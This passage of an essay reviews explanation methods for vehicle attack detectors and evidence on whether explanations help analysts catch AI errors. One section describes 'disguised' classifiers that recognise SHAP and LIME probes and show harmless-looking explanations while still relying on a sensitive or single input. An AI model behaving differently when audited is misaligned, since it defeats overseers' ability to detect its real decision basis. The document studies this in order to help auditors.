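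More convincing evidence comes from explanations that predict a detector's behaviour. Tian and Wang examined a detector that often missed forged engine-speed messages. According to the explanations, it relied on a running average of how many bits change from one message to the next, and treated a low value as a sign of attack. This makes some sense, because the attacker sent the same message repeatedly. But if the explanation is right, the detector should miss the first forged messages, while the average is still falling. In the sequence shown in the thesis, the average was 11.4, 4.8 and 1.9 for the first three forged messages, which the detector missed, and 0.8 for the fourth, which it caught.

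They also tested a suspected shortcut by training the detector not to use it. A detector trained on message floods filled only with zeros caught no floods with other contents, for an F1 score of 0. They then retrained it with a penalty for relying on the contents, and the F1 score rose to 0.61. This improvement suggests that relying on the contents had caused the detector to miss the other floods.

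The explanations failed completely on cars that were not in the detector's training data. The detector classified every message from these cars as normal, so SHAP and LIME could not change the classification by altering the inputs, and neither produced a valid explanation. Integrated Gradients still produced an explanation, but it was identical for every file in a test set and changed when Tian and Wang changed the random seed. Integrated Gradients got a perfect score in the thesis's stability test.

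An auditor should therefore check that a detector's verdict changes at all before reading any explanation of it. This check would have taken a few seconds with the VeReMi support vector machine.

### Models built to hide their reasons

SHAP and LIME can give misleading explanations of a model that detects when they are being used. Both methods run the model on altered copies of the data, which often look different from real data. A model that can distinguish the copies can produce harmless-looking outputs for them and behave as usual on everything else. Software in Volkswagen diesel cars, exposed in 2015, similarly recognised emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only while they lasted.

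In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) disguised classifiers that decided by a single sensitive feature, such as race or gender. They used data on criminal defendants, communities and loan applicants. The disguised classifiers still discriminated on real cases, but the explanations pointed to harmless features.

This requires control over the model. A supplier who wants to hide a weak detector from a manufacturer or an approval authority could do it, and so could an intruder who replaces the detector's software. Someone who can only send forged messages to a car could not.

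Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah reused the code from that work on their vehicle data. Their VeReMi model relied only on the east–west position, and their Sensor model relied on the message-format check. The disguised versions had an extra, meaningless input to divert attention. For single messages, SHAP ranked the meaningless input first on both datasets. LIME also ranked it first on the Sensor data, but on VeReMi it wrongly ranked the north–south position first. In all these cases the disguised model gave the same verdict as the original.

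Over repeated trials, the input the model actually used often still ranked second or third in the explanation. According to the paper, this gives analysts a chance to notice the deception. That seems optimistic, since every accurate explanation also has a second-ranked input.

The disguise works only if the model is good at recognising altered copies. On VeReMi, SHAP's explanations began to fail when the model's F1 score on this task reached about 0.4, and LIME's when it rose above 0.6. On the Sensor data, both became clearly vulnerable at around 0.7. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks. An auditor can also avoid the problem by testing the detector on genuine recordings and staged attacks, which contain no altered copies.

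### Why explanation methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree even when nobody is cheating. In the forged position message example, a detector gave 0.9 to a car standing where cars don't normally stand and 0.1 to everything else. Suppose "standing" means slower than 1 km/h. Four common methods then divide the credit as follows.

| Method | Question it answers | Speed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
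| Gradient | How much does the score move if the input changes very slightly? | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP | What is the input's average contribution, compared with mixed traffic? | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| LIME | How steep is the straight line that best fits the altered copies? | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Occlusion | How far does the score fall if a typical value replaces the input? | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Each row correctly measures something different. The gradient is zero because the score would be the same if the car were reported at 0.1 km/h or ten centimetres further on. Occlusion gives both inputs full credit because changing either one cancels the alert. An analyst can't tell from two bars labelled "importance" which of these measures they show.

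Bhusal and colleagues found the same thing in practice when they applied seven methods to one alert, raised on a sequence of ten events by a detector of anomalies in system logs. Three methods gave the most weight to the first event, the receipt of a block of data, while others treated it as evidence against an anomaly. Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion gave more weight to an event that recurred later in the sequence. A log expert with over ten years' experience was surprised that the first event ranked so high and asked for a measure of each method's confidence, which none of the methods could provide.

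According to *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists interviewed encountered conflicting explanations in their daily work. Tian and Wang found such a conflict in vehicle data when they studied attacks that send messages with random identifiers. Integrated Gradients and SHAP attributed the detections mainly to irregular timing, whereas LIME ranked the variety of the message contents first. The attackers in this dataset had filled most of the contents with the same value, so the detector had apparently learned that *low* variety indicates a random attack. An analyst who saw only the timing explanation would have missed this.

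Studies even disagree about which method is more stable. Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah found SHAP more stable than LIME, but in the Chalmers thesis LIME was more stable, scoring 0.52 to 0.63 against 0.38 to 0.40 for SHAP. The settings probably explain much of the disagreement. Tian and Wang allowed SHAP 100 altered samples per explanation for a detector with dozens of inputs. VeReMi's six inputs form only 64 possible groups, so 100 samples would be plenty, but 40 inputs form about a trillion.

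Nazat and Abdallah responded to the conflict by combining methods in a follow-up study. It counts how often SHAP, LIME and a third method, DALEX, rank an input near the top across six detectors, keeps the frequent ones, and measures how accurately three new classifiers perform with them. This is a reasonable way to choose inputs for a new detector. But it has the same problem as retraining when used to check explanations, because the new classifiers' accuracy doesn't show what the original detectors relied on. A majority vote also offers little protection against a flaw that several methods share, and SHAP and LIME both rely on altered copies of the input.

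### A theorem about what attributions can't show

Engineers often want to know what a detector would do if a message were slightly different. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of attribution methods can't be relied on to answer this.

The family consists of methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if the shares add up to the difference between the score and the average score on the reference data:

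$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)],$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the flagged message and $\mu$ the reference data. (This has nothing to do with the completeness score in the vehicle benchmark.) A method is *linear* if, whenever the model just adds up separate functions of each input, every input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

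The theorem makes two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around its flagged value, and some of the reference data lie outside the range of values that the engineer is asking about.
2. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and to follow bent straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition. Linear models don't.

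Suppose an engineer uses only the attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the detector, for example that the score rises with speed near the flagged value or that it falls. Let the specificity be the guaranteed chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and the sensitivity the guaranteed chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

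A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

Suppose, for example, that two detectors take reported speed as their only input. Both score 120 km/h at 0.9 and average 0.1 on reference traffic that never exceeds 100 km/h. Near 120, detector A's score rises by 0.01 for each additional km/h, while detector B's falls by 0.01. Completeness requires SHAP to give speed the whole difference of 0.8 in both cases. If the alert threshold is 0.87, detector A scores a forged message of 125 km/h at 0.95 and raises an alert, while detector B scores it at 0.85 and misses it. An engineer can't tell from the share of 0.8 which detector is in the car.

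The theorem concerns the worst case over all models of the given type, so it doesn't imply that SHAP misleads about every real detector. As stated, it doesn't cover decision trees, because their scores change in steps. It also doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, and a gradient correctly shows the effect of an infinitesimally small change to the input.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on ordinary datasets, none of them from vehicles. They then tested whether explanation methods could show which way the output would move when an input changed, and whether the model was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

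Their alternative is to run the model many times and compare the outputs. The engineer with the speed detector can submit messages at 115, 120, 125 and 130 km/h and read the scores. This takes milliseconds and needs no theory of how to divide credit among the inputs, but the engineer must first decide what to test. It also requires access to the detector, which an outside investigator may not have.

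### Faithful explanations of false alerts

An explanation that passes every test of faithfulness can still do harm when the alert is false, because it gives a specific, accurate reason for the detector's wrong conclusion. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) reports this problem with KAIROS, a detector for computers rather than vehicles. KAIROS tracks which programs start other programs, open files or connect to the network, and flags events it can't predict.

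Their explanations did well on a recorded attack in which a web server started a command shell. Deleting that event from the data cut the anomaly score by 78% and removed the alert, while deleting an event the explanation had ranked low changed the score by at most 3%. Over a wider set of events, deleting the highlighted part lowered the model's probability by 0.82, and keeping only that part lowered it by 0.15.

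After the attack, KAIROS also flagged some harmless events, such as a maintenance process doing something unusual. The explanation correctly highlighted the unusual events. Dhanuka and Rastogi concede that this explanation "might justify a false positive", but argue that it could equally help an analyst notice that the model had overreacted to routine maintenance. They didn't run a formal user study, so they can't say which happens more often.

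The same could happen in a car when a software update or a repair changes the timing of messages. Without an explanation, the analyst might start by asking whether the car had been in a workshop. But a long bar next to "message interval" looks like precise technical evidence of tampering. Faithfulness tests don't separate these cases, because restoring the usual interval would cancel the alert whether a mechanic or an attacker had changed it.

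### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that where mistakes could do serious harm, people should use a model they can read from the start instead of trying to explain a black box. If an explanation agreed with the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when. Rudin expects readable models to lose little or no accuracy on structured data with meaningful inputs.

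The usual reply to Rudin is that readable models are less accurate. Bhusal and colleagues make this argument about raw data such as system logs, where complex deep models often outperform simpler ones. Both could be right, since Rudin's claim is about meaningful inputs rather than raw data.

Vehicle data of Rudin's kind support Rudin. These are the best accuracies that Nazat, Arreche and Abdallah report for each type of model after tuning:

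| Model | VeReMi | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost with one-question trees | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Single decision tree | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Support vector machine | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The points system performs best on both datasets, and an engineer can reduce it to one scoring table per input. The comparison shows that readability didn't require giving up accuracy here. It doesn't show that readable models beat good deep ones, because the neural network had only a single small hidden layer and little training. A readable model can still be bad, but an auditor can look for signs of this. On VeReMi, an auditor could plot AdaBoost's points against the east–west coordinate, and sharp jumps at particular places would suggest that it had memorised those places.

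Explanations are harder to judge on raw CAN traffic. Tian and Wang fitted a decision tree to imitate their neural network on the CAN-MIRGU data, and it matched 97.6% of the network's outputs. That match may be weak grounds for replacing the network with the tree, because 98.5% of the messages in the network's test data were normal. If the comparison used the same mix, a tree that always answered "normal" would have matched about as well. Tian and Wang also point out that the tree mostly reflects patterns in the attacks, not the network's internal logic.

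The network's F1 scores on CAN-MIRGU ranged from 0.91 to above 0.99, but a network of the same design scored 0 on cars in can-train-and-test that weren't in its training data. A readable model wouldn't need to match the CAN-MIRGU scores to be more useful to a manufacturer, as long as it did moderately well on every car.

Some approaches fall in between. Tian and Wang trained their network to concentrate on fewer inputs, which leaves less to explain, and report that it stayed accurate, but the network still isn't readable. Kim and Jeong's X-SPUR needs no separate explanation method, so an analyst can trust that the fields it marks raised the score. But the model that predicts what each field should contain is as opaque as before.

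## What it means to catch a detector's error

A faithful explanation may still make no difference to the person who reads it. The fourth premise of the argument is that people who see a detector's reasons catch more of its errors, so a test of this premise has to count the errors they catch. Studies of explanations often measure something easier, such as trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what people do with the advice. An analyst who distrusts a detector may still accept its alerts because the queue is long.

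| Outcome | How a study measures it | How it can rise without better oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings of how competent the detector seems | People trust it more than it deserves |
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how helpful the explanation was | A clear explanation of a wrong verdict pleases people |
| Understanding | People predict what the detector will do | They know the detector well but not what happened on the road |
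| Joint accuracy | Share of final decisions that are correct | People accept more of everything, and most of it is right |
| Errors caught | Share of the detector's wrong outputs that people reject | People reject more of everything, including real attacks |

The premise is about the last row, but that row needs to be read alongside the share of *correct* outputs that people reject, because an analyst who dismissed every alert would catch every false one.

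Someone who accepts a false alert may have reached the same conclusion without the detector. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when a person first judges correctly, then switches after seeing wrong advice. This measure better separates the detector's influence from the person's own error, but it requires a verdict recorded before the alert appears, and few analysts record one.

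### A hundred alerts

Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, of which 80 correctly flag an attack or a fault and 20 are false. One group of analysts judges the alerts without explanations, and then a similar group judges them with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 72 | 79 |
| Right alerts rejected | 8 | 1 |
| False alerts rejected | 10 | 4 |
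| False alerts accepted | 10 | 16 |
| **Correct judgements** | **82** | **83** |

Accuracy rises by one point, but people catch 4 of the detector's errors instead of 10. Reporting only accuracy would make the explanations look like a small success.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show how general the problem is. Suppose people can't tell right advice from wrong at all, and simply accept a share $A$ of it at random. If the system is right with probability $a$, their expected accuracy is

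$$aA + (1-a)(1-A),$$

which increases with $A$ whenever the system is right more than half the time. Anything that makes people more agreeable will then raise their accuracy, whether or not it contains information.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two things that changed in the example. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI, with the system's errors as the signal. Let $H$ be the share of false alerts that people reject and $F$ the share of right alerts that they reject. Using the formulas in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), their sensitivity $d'$ and their criterion $c$ are

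$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\bigr],$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that people are better at telling false alerts from right ones. A higher $c$ means that they want stronger grounds before they reject anything.

Without explanations, $H$ is 0.5 and $F$ is 0.1, so $d'$ is 1.28 and $c$ is 0.64. With explanations, $H$ is 0.2 and $F$ is 0.0125, so $d'$ is 1.40 and $c$ is 1.54. People given explanations are much more reluctant to reject an alert but hardly any better at knowing which ones to reject. Even the small gain in $d'$ depends on a single rejected alert, and after the usual correction for small counts, $d'$ rises only from 1.25 to 1.29.

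Whether the explanations help depends on the job. With them, an analyst doing triage dismisses seven fewer real attacks but makes six more wasted investigations, which is probably worthwhile. But if dismissing an attack is more than four times as bad as a wasted investigation, it would be better still to investigate all 100 alerts without having anyone judge them. For an engineer who wants to know what is wrong with the detector, the explanations only make things worse, because the false alerts are the evidence and only four of them now get noticed.

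The example also assumes that most of the detector's alerts are right. Suppose people reject the same shares of right and false alerts as before, but only 20 of the 100 alerts are right. Correct judgements then *fall* from 58 to about 36. The break-even point is where about 77% of alerts are right. Attacks on vehicles are so rare that most alerts are likely to be false. An explanation that merely made people more accepting of alerts would therefore do much more harm in this setting than in a typical experiment, where the AI is usually right.

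### Errors that raise no alert

Now suppose the same traffic contained five more attacks that raised no alert. None of the analysts' 100 explanations would be about those five, however good the explanations were.

Methods such as SHAP can explain a low score as easily as a high one, but someone has to choose which message to explain, and anyone who knew which one to choose would already have found the miss. An engineer can sometimes find a miss indirectly, as with the forged engine-speed messages that Tian and Wang studied. In that case, the explanations gave reason to suspect an error, but the evidence for it came from the unflagged messages.

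A display of what the system perceives can reveal some misses directly. If a screen draws a box around each object the car has registered, a safety driver can notice that a pedestrian visible through the windscreen has no box. This works because the driver's own view is a second source of information. The display would not reveal a forged speed message on the CAN bus, because it would show the forged speed, unless it also showed the speed from another source, such as satellite positioning.

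The other option is to check a random sample of the data that the detector passed as normal. The arithmetic is the same as for staged attacks. If one camera frame in 1,000 contains an unregistered pedestrian, a sample of 3,000 frames has a 95% chance of including such a frame, and a person can look through that many. Sampling is far less practical for attack messages. If one message in ten million is an attack and the detector misses 1% of attacks, the sample would need three billion messages for the same chance, and a reviewer who looked at a missed attack might not recognise it.

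Engineers therefore have to sample selectively to find missed attacks. They can look first at messages that scored just below the threshold, or at messages that a second detector with different inputs flagged. Near-threshold sampling would find a forged message that scored 9 against a threshold of 10, but not a masquerade so well made that it scored 1, so staged attacks remain necessary.

### What the meta-analyses measure

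In most experiments on explanations, members of the public classify reviews, prices or pictures with an AI's advice. These experiments don't involve vehicles or anomaly detectors, but they are the best evidence on how explanations change people's responses to advice in general. There are now enough of them to pool their results.

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies from 27 articles. People given AI advice with explanations outperformed people given no advice by 0.52 standard deviations. In a fairer comparison, with people given the same kind of advice without explanations (7,706 participants), the gain was 0.09 standard deviations, roughly enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Excluding studies at high risk of bias reduced this gain to 0.07, which was no longer statistically significant.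 Feature attributions, the kind of explanation most often proposed for vehicle detectors, had a gain of 0.11, but Haag found no reliable difference between types of explanation.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find 420 papers on generative AI and extract their data. People working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI explained itself, but those experiments also differed from the others in their tasks and participants, so the explanations may not be the cause.

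Neither meta-analysis measures how many of the AI's errors people catch. Haag measured accuracy, and people could gain 0.09 in accuracy while catching fewer of the AI's mistakes, as in the example of the 100 alerts. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. The interventions tested in those studies, including explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so they are weak evidence about trained analysts.

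### Experiments that count the errors

The 100-alert pattern occurs in practice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw written explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or both.

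| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |

The explanations did not clearly cause the result in the last row. Averaged over the conditions, they lowered the share of errors caught from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance, and raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The separate verdicts had a larger effect, lowering the share of errors caught from 41.9% to 35.8%. Nearly all of that drop came from listings where the two verdicts agreed. People took the agreement as confirmation, although the AI was wrong just as often when its verdicts agreed as when they conflicted. Every group also scored below the 75% it would have got by accepting all the advice.

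Displays that list what each of a car's sensors has found can mislead drivers. Camera and radar are separate instruments, so their agreement is better evidence than two matching answers from one language model. But if a single network interprets the data from both, it can make the same mistake twice, and a driver who sees two ticks on the display will probably not think of that.

Explanations may also help and mislead the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether twelve cars cost more or less than $15,000. About half saw SHAP explanations. The model was 98% accurate, so the researchers tampered with its input data until it was wrong on half of the cases. This makes the set-up unusually close to an attack with forged messages. On average, each participant abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice about once, and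 corrected a wrong judgement after right advice 0.6 times.

People who found the AI's reasoning clear were less likely to make the harmful switch, other things being equal (standardised effect −0.26). But they also thought the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with making that switch more often (+0.43 together), for a net effect of +0.17.

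Matschak and colleagues describe this as a double-edged effect of explanations, which is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The ratings come from a survey after the task, so people who had followed the AI may have called it clear and competent to justify themselves. The researchers did assign the explanations at random, but these had a correlation of only 0.105 with harmful switches, too small to distinguish from zero with 200 people.

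Other recent experiments had similar results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, mostly when it was wrong, and accuracy barely changed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that text explanations led people with no AI experience to switch to a wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience.

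In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used signal detection theory to study how 290 people decided whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them received recommended answers from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation led people to answer "yes" on weaker evidence, most of all when it came with an explanation, but neither the recommendation nor the explanation made them better at the task. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed roughly as much evidence to answer "yes" as people with no AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Benk and Miller measured errors in the task, not the AI errors that people caught, so their result bears on the premise only indirectly. If it carries over to triage, an analyst who sees the verdict "attack" first would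 need less evidence to agree with it than one who starts from the log.

### The cost of checking

The recent results mostly refine a finding from 2021. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on beer reviews, book reviews and law-school admission questions, with about 100 participants per condition. The AI was roughly as accurate as the people, so each could gain from the other. The advice helped, but explaining it didn't help further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

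One response to over-reliance on AI was to make people think before they could agree with it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people choose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These groups accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the suggestion and its explanation immediately. They also liked the designs less, and the designs that reduced over-reliance most got the worst ratings. A manufacturer that chose a display by user satisfaction might therefore pick one that leads people to accept more of the detector's errors.

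Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked whether accepting wrong advice might be a sensible way to save effort. In the five studies reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to check. They made little difference when the maze was easy, because people could check the answer without them.

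As a rough example, suppose 20% of an analyst's alerts are false, a needless investigation takes 30 minutes, and checking an alert first takes 8 minutes. A check then saves an average of 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes but takes 8, so a busy analyst will skip it. An explanation that points to the right log entry might cut the check to 3 minutes and make it worthwhile. But if the explanation is also so convincing that the analyst now expects only 5% of alerts to be false, the expected saving falls to 1.5 minutes and the analyst still skips the check.

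Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) reviews the experiments and argues that an explanation helps people outperform the AI only if they can use it to verify the answer. Anyone can verify a path drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall. A list of feature attributions usually doesn't allow such a check. "Position +0.45" shows what raised the score, but an analyst can't tell from it whether the position is false. A driver can check "Camera and radar see a clear lane" by looking up.

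*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a pattern that fits the rule. People who used the underlying evidence more reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations more reported relying on it more. This is only a correlation, and sceptical people may just be more likely to look at the evidence.

Motivation also matters. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), where most of the advice was wrong, people rewarded for accuracy sought advice less and answered more accurately. Personality may also play a part, though the direction of its effect is unclear. In Cau and Spano (2025), when the AI was wrong and its confidence was low, explanations of single predictions reduced over-reliance among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among those who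 do.

People also need to find out when the advice was wrong. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an adviser only if they were told the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. According to *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), only 10 of the 74 studies in a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included conditions where people learned the outcome.

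Analysts who dismiss a vehicle alert may never learn whether it was real. Airports partly solve this problem for baggage screeners by occasionally inserting the image of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and telling the screener afterwards whether they caught it. A vehicle security operations centre could do the same with staged attacks and known false alerts. The analysts would learn how often the detector is wrong, and the centre could directly count the errors they catch with and without explanations.

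## Evidence from security analysts

No vehicle security operations centre seems to have published how many detector errors its analysts catch, with or without explanations. The nearest evidence comes from analysts who protect office networks. They see logins, emails and file transfers instead of speed messages, but like vehicle analysts they work through long queues of alerts, most of them false because attacks are rare. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that an average centre gets 3,832 alerts a day and ignores 62% of them.

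Most security operations centres divide the work into tiers. Tier 1 analysts dismiss or escalate incoming alerts, Tier 2 analysts investigate the escalated ones, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for hidden attacks and refine the detection rules. Research with these analysts mostly records their opinions of explanations. Few experiments score their judgements, and those are small.

### What analysts ask for

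Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 security staff online and interviewed 24 analysts from all three tiers, with a median of four years' experience. The interviewees wanted a short summary, signs of a known attack (such as a web address already on a blacklist) and a recommended next step. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions during live triage. One complained that a popular detection platform "doesn't have the organizational perspective". These findings come from interview quotations, without a count of how many of the 248 survey respondents agreed.

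In an example from the same paper, a log records a failed login by an invalid user called "admin" from a network address. SHAP gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the address, all of which the analyst can already read in the log. Rastogi and colleagues would instead report the context the analysts were missing: the same address tried to log in to other machines, "admin" isn't a valid account on this one, and the attempts match a known attack campaign. This context is much more useful to an analyst, but it comes from other machines' logs, the company's account records and an outside intelligence service, so it wouldn't tell an engineer what the detector relied on.

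Analysts also depend on unwritten knowledge. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months in a university's operations centre, where most of the analysts were students. Triage there required formal procedures and local knowledge of systems, users and recurring alerts. For example, a SHAP value for "bytes sent" would only confirm that a transfer was large, but an analyst who knows that a physics laboratory copies its data to another site every Sunday night can dismiss the alert in a minute.

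Other interviews support this. According to Rastogi and colleagues, earlier work by Mink and colleagues found that learned security tools often lack explanations with enough context to act on. Feature scores still have some use, since analysts interviewed about SHAP and LIME in 2022 valued having the important parts of an alert highlighted. In *Explainable AI for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Durojaye and Naiseh had nine domain experts assess LIME explanations. The experts' opinions differed, although the detector was more than 99% accurate.

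The analysts whom Rastogi and colleagues interviewed also wanted explanations that connect several alerts into one story, since a single alert is often just one step of an attack. Such stories can misdescribe the log, as the paper's sample story does. The log has three entries: a failed password for "admin", a switch from "admin" to the unrestricted root account, and an outgoing connection. The story describes "brute-force access", which means guessing many passwords, but the log contains only one failed password. It also classifies the events under an attack technique for the Windows command shell, although the log comes from a Unix-type system. An analyst would have to check the log to notice either mistake.

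Reading explanations also adds to analysts' work. Singh and Mulgund (2025), in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*, interviewed twelve analysts, detection engineers and heads of security. They describe an "explanation load", in which staff who once struggled with raw events now have to read and verify confidence scores, feature attributions and records of where the data came from. They also found that decisions to override the AI depend partly on what people can defend under scrutiny.

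That last finding matters for catching false alerts, because an explanation could make analysts more reluctant to reject an alert even if it didn't convince them. If an analyst dismisses an alert that came with a detailed explanation and the attack turns out to be real, the explanation is on file as a warning the analyst ignored. Escalating a false alert takes half an hour and embarrasses nobody.

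### Accepting a less accurate tool

Rastogi and colleagues report that participants were "consistently willing to accept" explained outputs even when accuracy was lower, as long as the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. The researchers take this as support for explanations that fit the analyst's role and situation, but this willingness could also be over-reliance.

Both readings can be right, depending on what analysts do with the evidence. Suppose an analyst has eight hours for 200 alerts. Detector A is right on 95% of them but gives no evidence, so each verdict takes eight minutes to check. The analyst checks 60 and has to trust the detector on the other 140, of which about 7 will be wrong. Detector B is right on only 85%, but it gives evidence that the analyst can check in two minutes. The analyst therefore has time to check all 200 verdicts and, if each check is conclusive,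 finds all 30 that are wrong. In that case, it is sensible to prefer detector B. But if the analyst finds its evidence convincing and skips the checks, 30 wrong verdicts get through, compared with about 7 for detector A.

The survey and interviews can't show which of these happens, because nobody judged alerts whose correct answers were known. The findings give a single analyst as an example of the willingness to accept lower accuracy. That analyst thought extra information that was "60%" accurate could still save time in almost 60% of cases, and experience with the tool would show which cases those were. This expectation is optimistic, because analysts gain that experience only if they later find out which explanations were wrong.

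Rastogi and colleagues also draw a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They made it by coding interview statements for trust and level of detail, then averaging the trust scores. For example, someone who said they would trust a quick summary counted as high trust at moderate detail. The peak of the curve is therefore the amount of explanation analysts expect to like, and they might catch more errors with an amount they like less.

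Assertive wording can also make people more likely to accept a recommendation without giving them more evidence. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) had people triage simulated alerts with recommendations from an AI, some of which were deliberately misleading. Participants accepted more recommendations when the language was assertive than when it was hedged, and several mentioned the tone when they justified their decisions. Some gradually stopped scrutinising the recommendations and decided faster. If vehicle analysts react similarly, they would check "this position is false" less often than "this position may be false", even if both came from the same anomaly score.

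A second result of that experiment is less convincing. Malamas and Koutras report that people who met errors early in the session stayed sceptical, even after the AI improved. But they also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so the early errors alone can't explain why some participants became sceptical and others didn't. They don't report how many people took part, and not all participants were professional analysts.

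Inexperienced people may be especially easy to persuade. Rajhans (2025) tested several styles of explanation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* and found that novices sometimes accepted fluent prose uncritically, while professionals preferred explanations they could examine or change. Rajhans nevertheless recommends prose as the main style for trainees, with a more testable style available on request.

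Rastogi and colleagues make a similar choice in CORTEX, their proposed system for adapting explanations to the reader. They warn that Tier 1 analysts could place "blind faith" in an authoritative explanation that they don't fully understand. But in their phishing example, Tier 1 analysts see only a label, a threat score of 91 out of 100, a short summary and an instruction to isolate the device. The log timeline appears at Tier 2 and the feature attributions at Tier 3. Showing Tier 1 analysts less is reasonable because they have the least time and interviewees disliked clutter. However, they are also the most likely to accept a wrong verdict, and they get less information than the other tiers for checking it.

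### Experiments with scored judgements

Rajhans, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recruited 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four in each explanation style, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives. The prose explanations were two or three sentences long. The counterfactual explanations sometimes had sliders for trying out changes to the alert. The hybrid showed a confidence bar and let people open a written explanation.

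| | Confidence bar | Prose | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Mental effort (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first judgement | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

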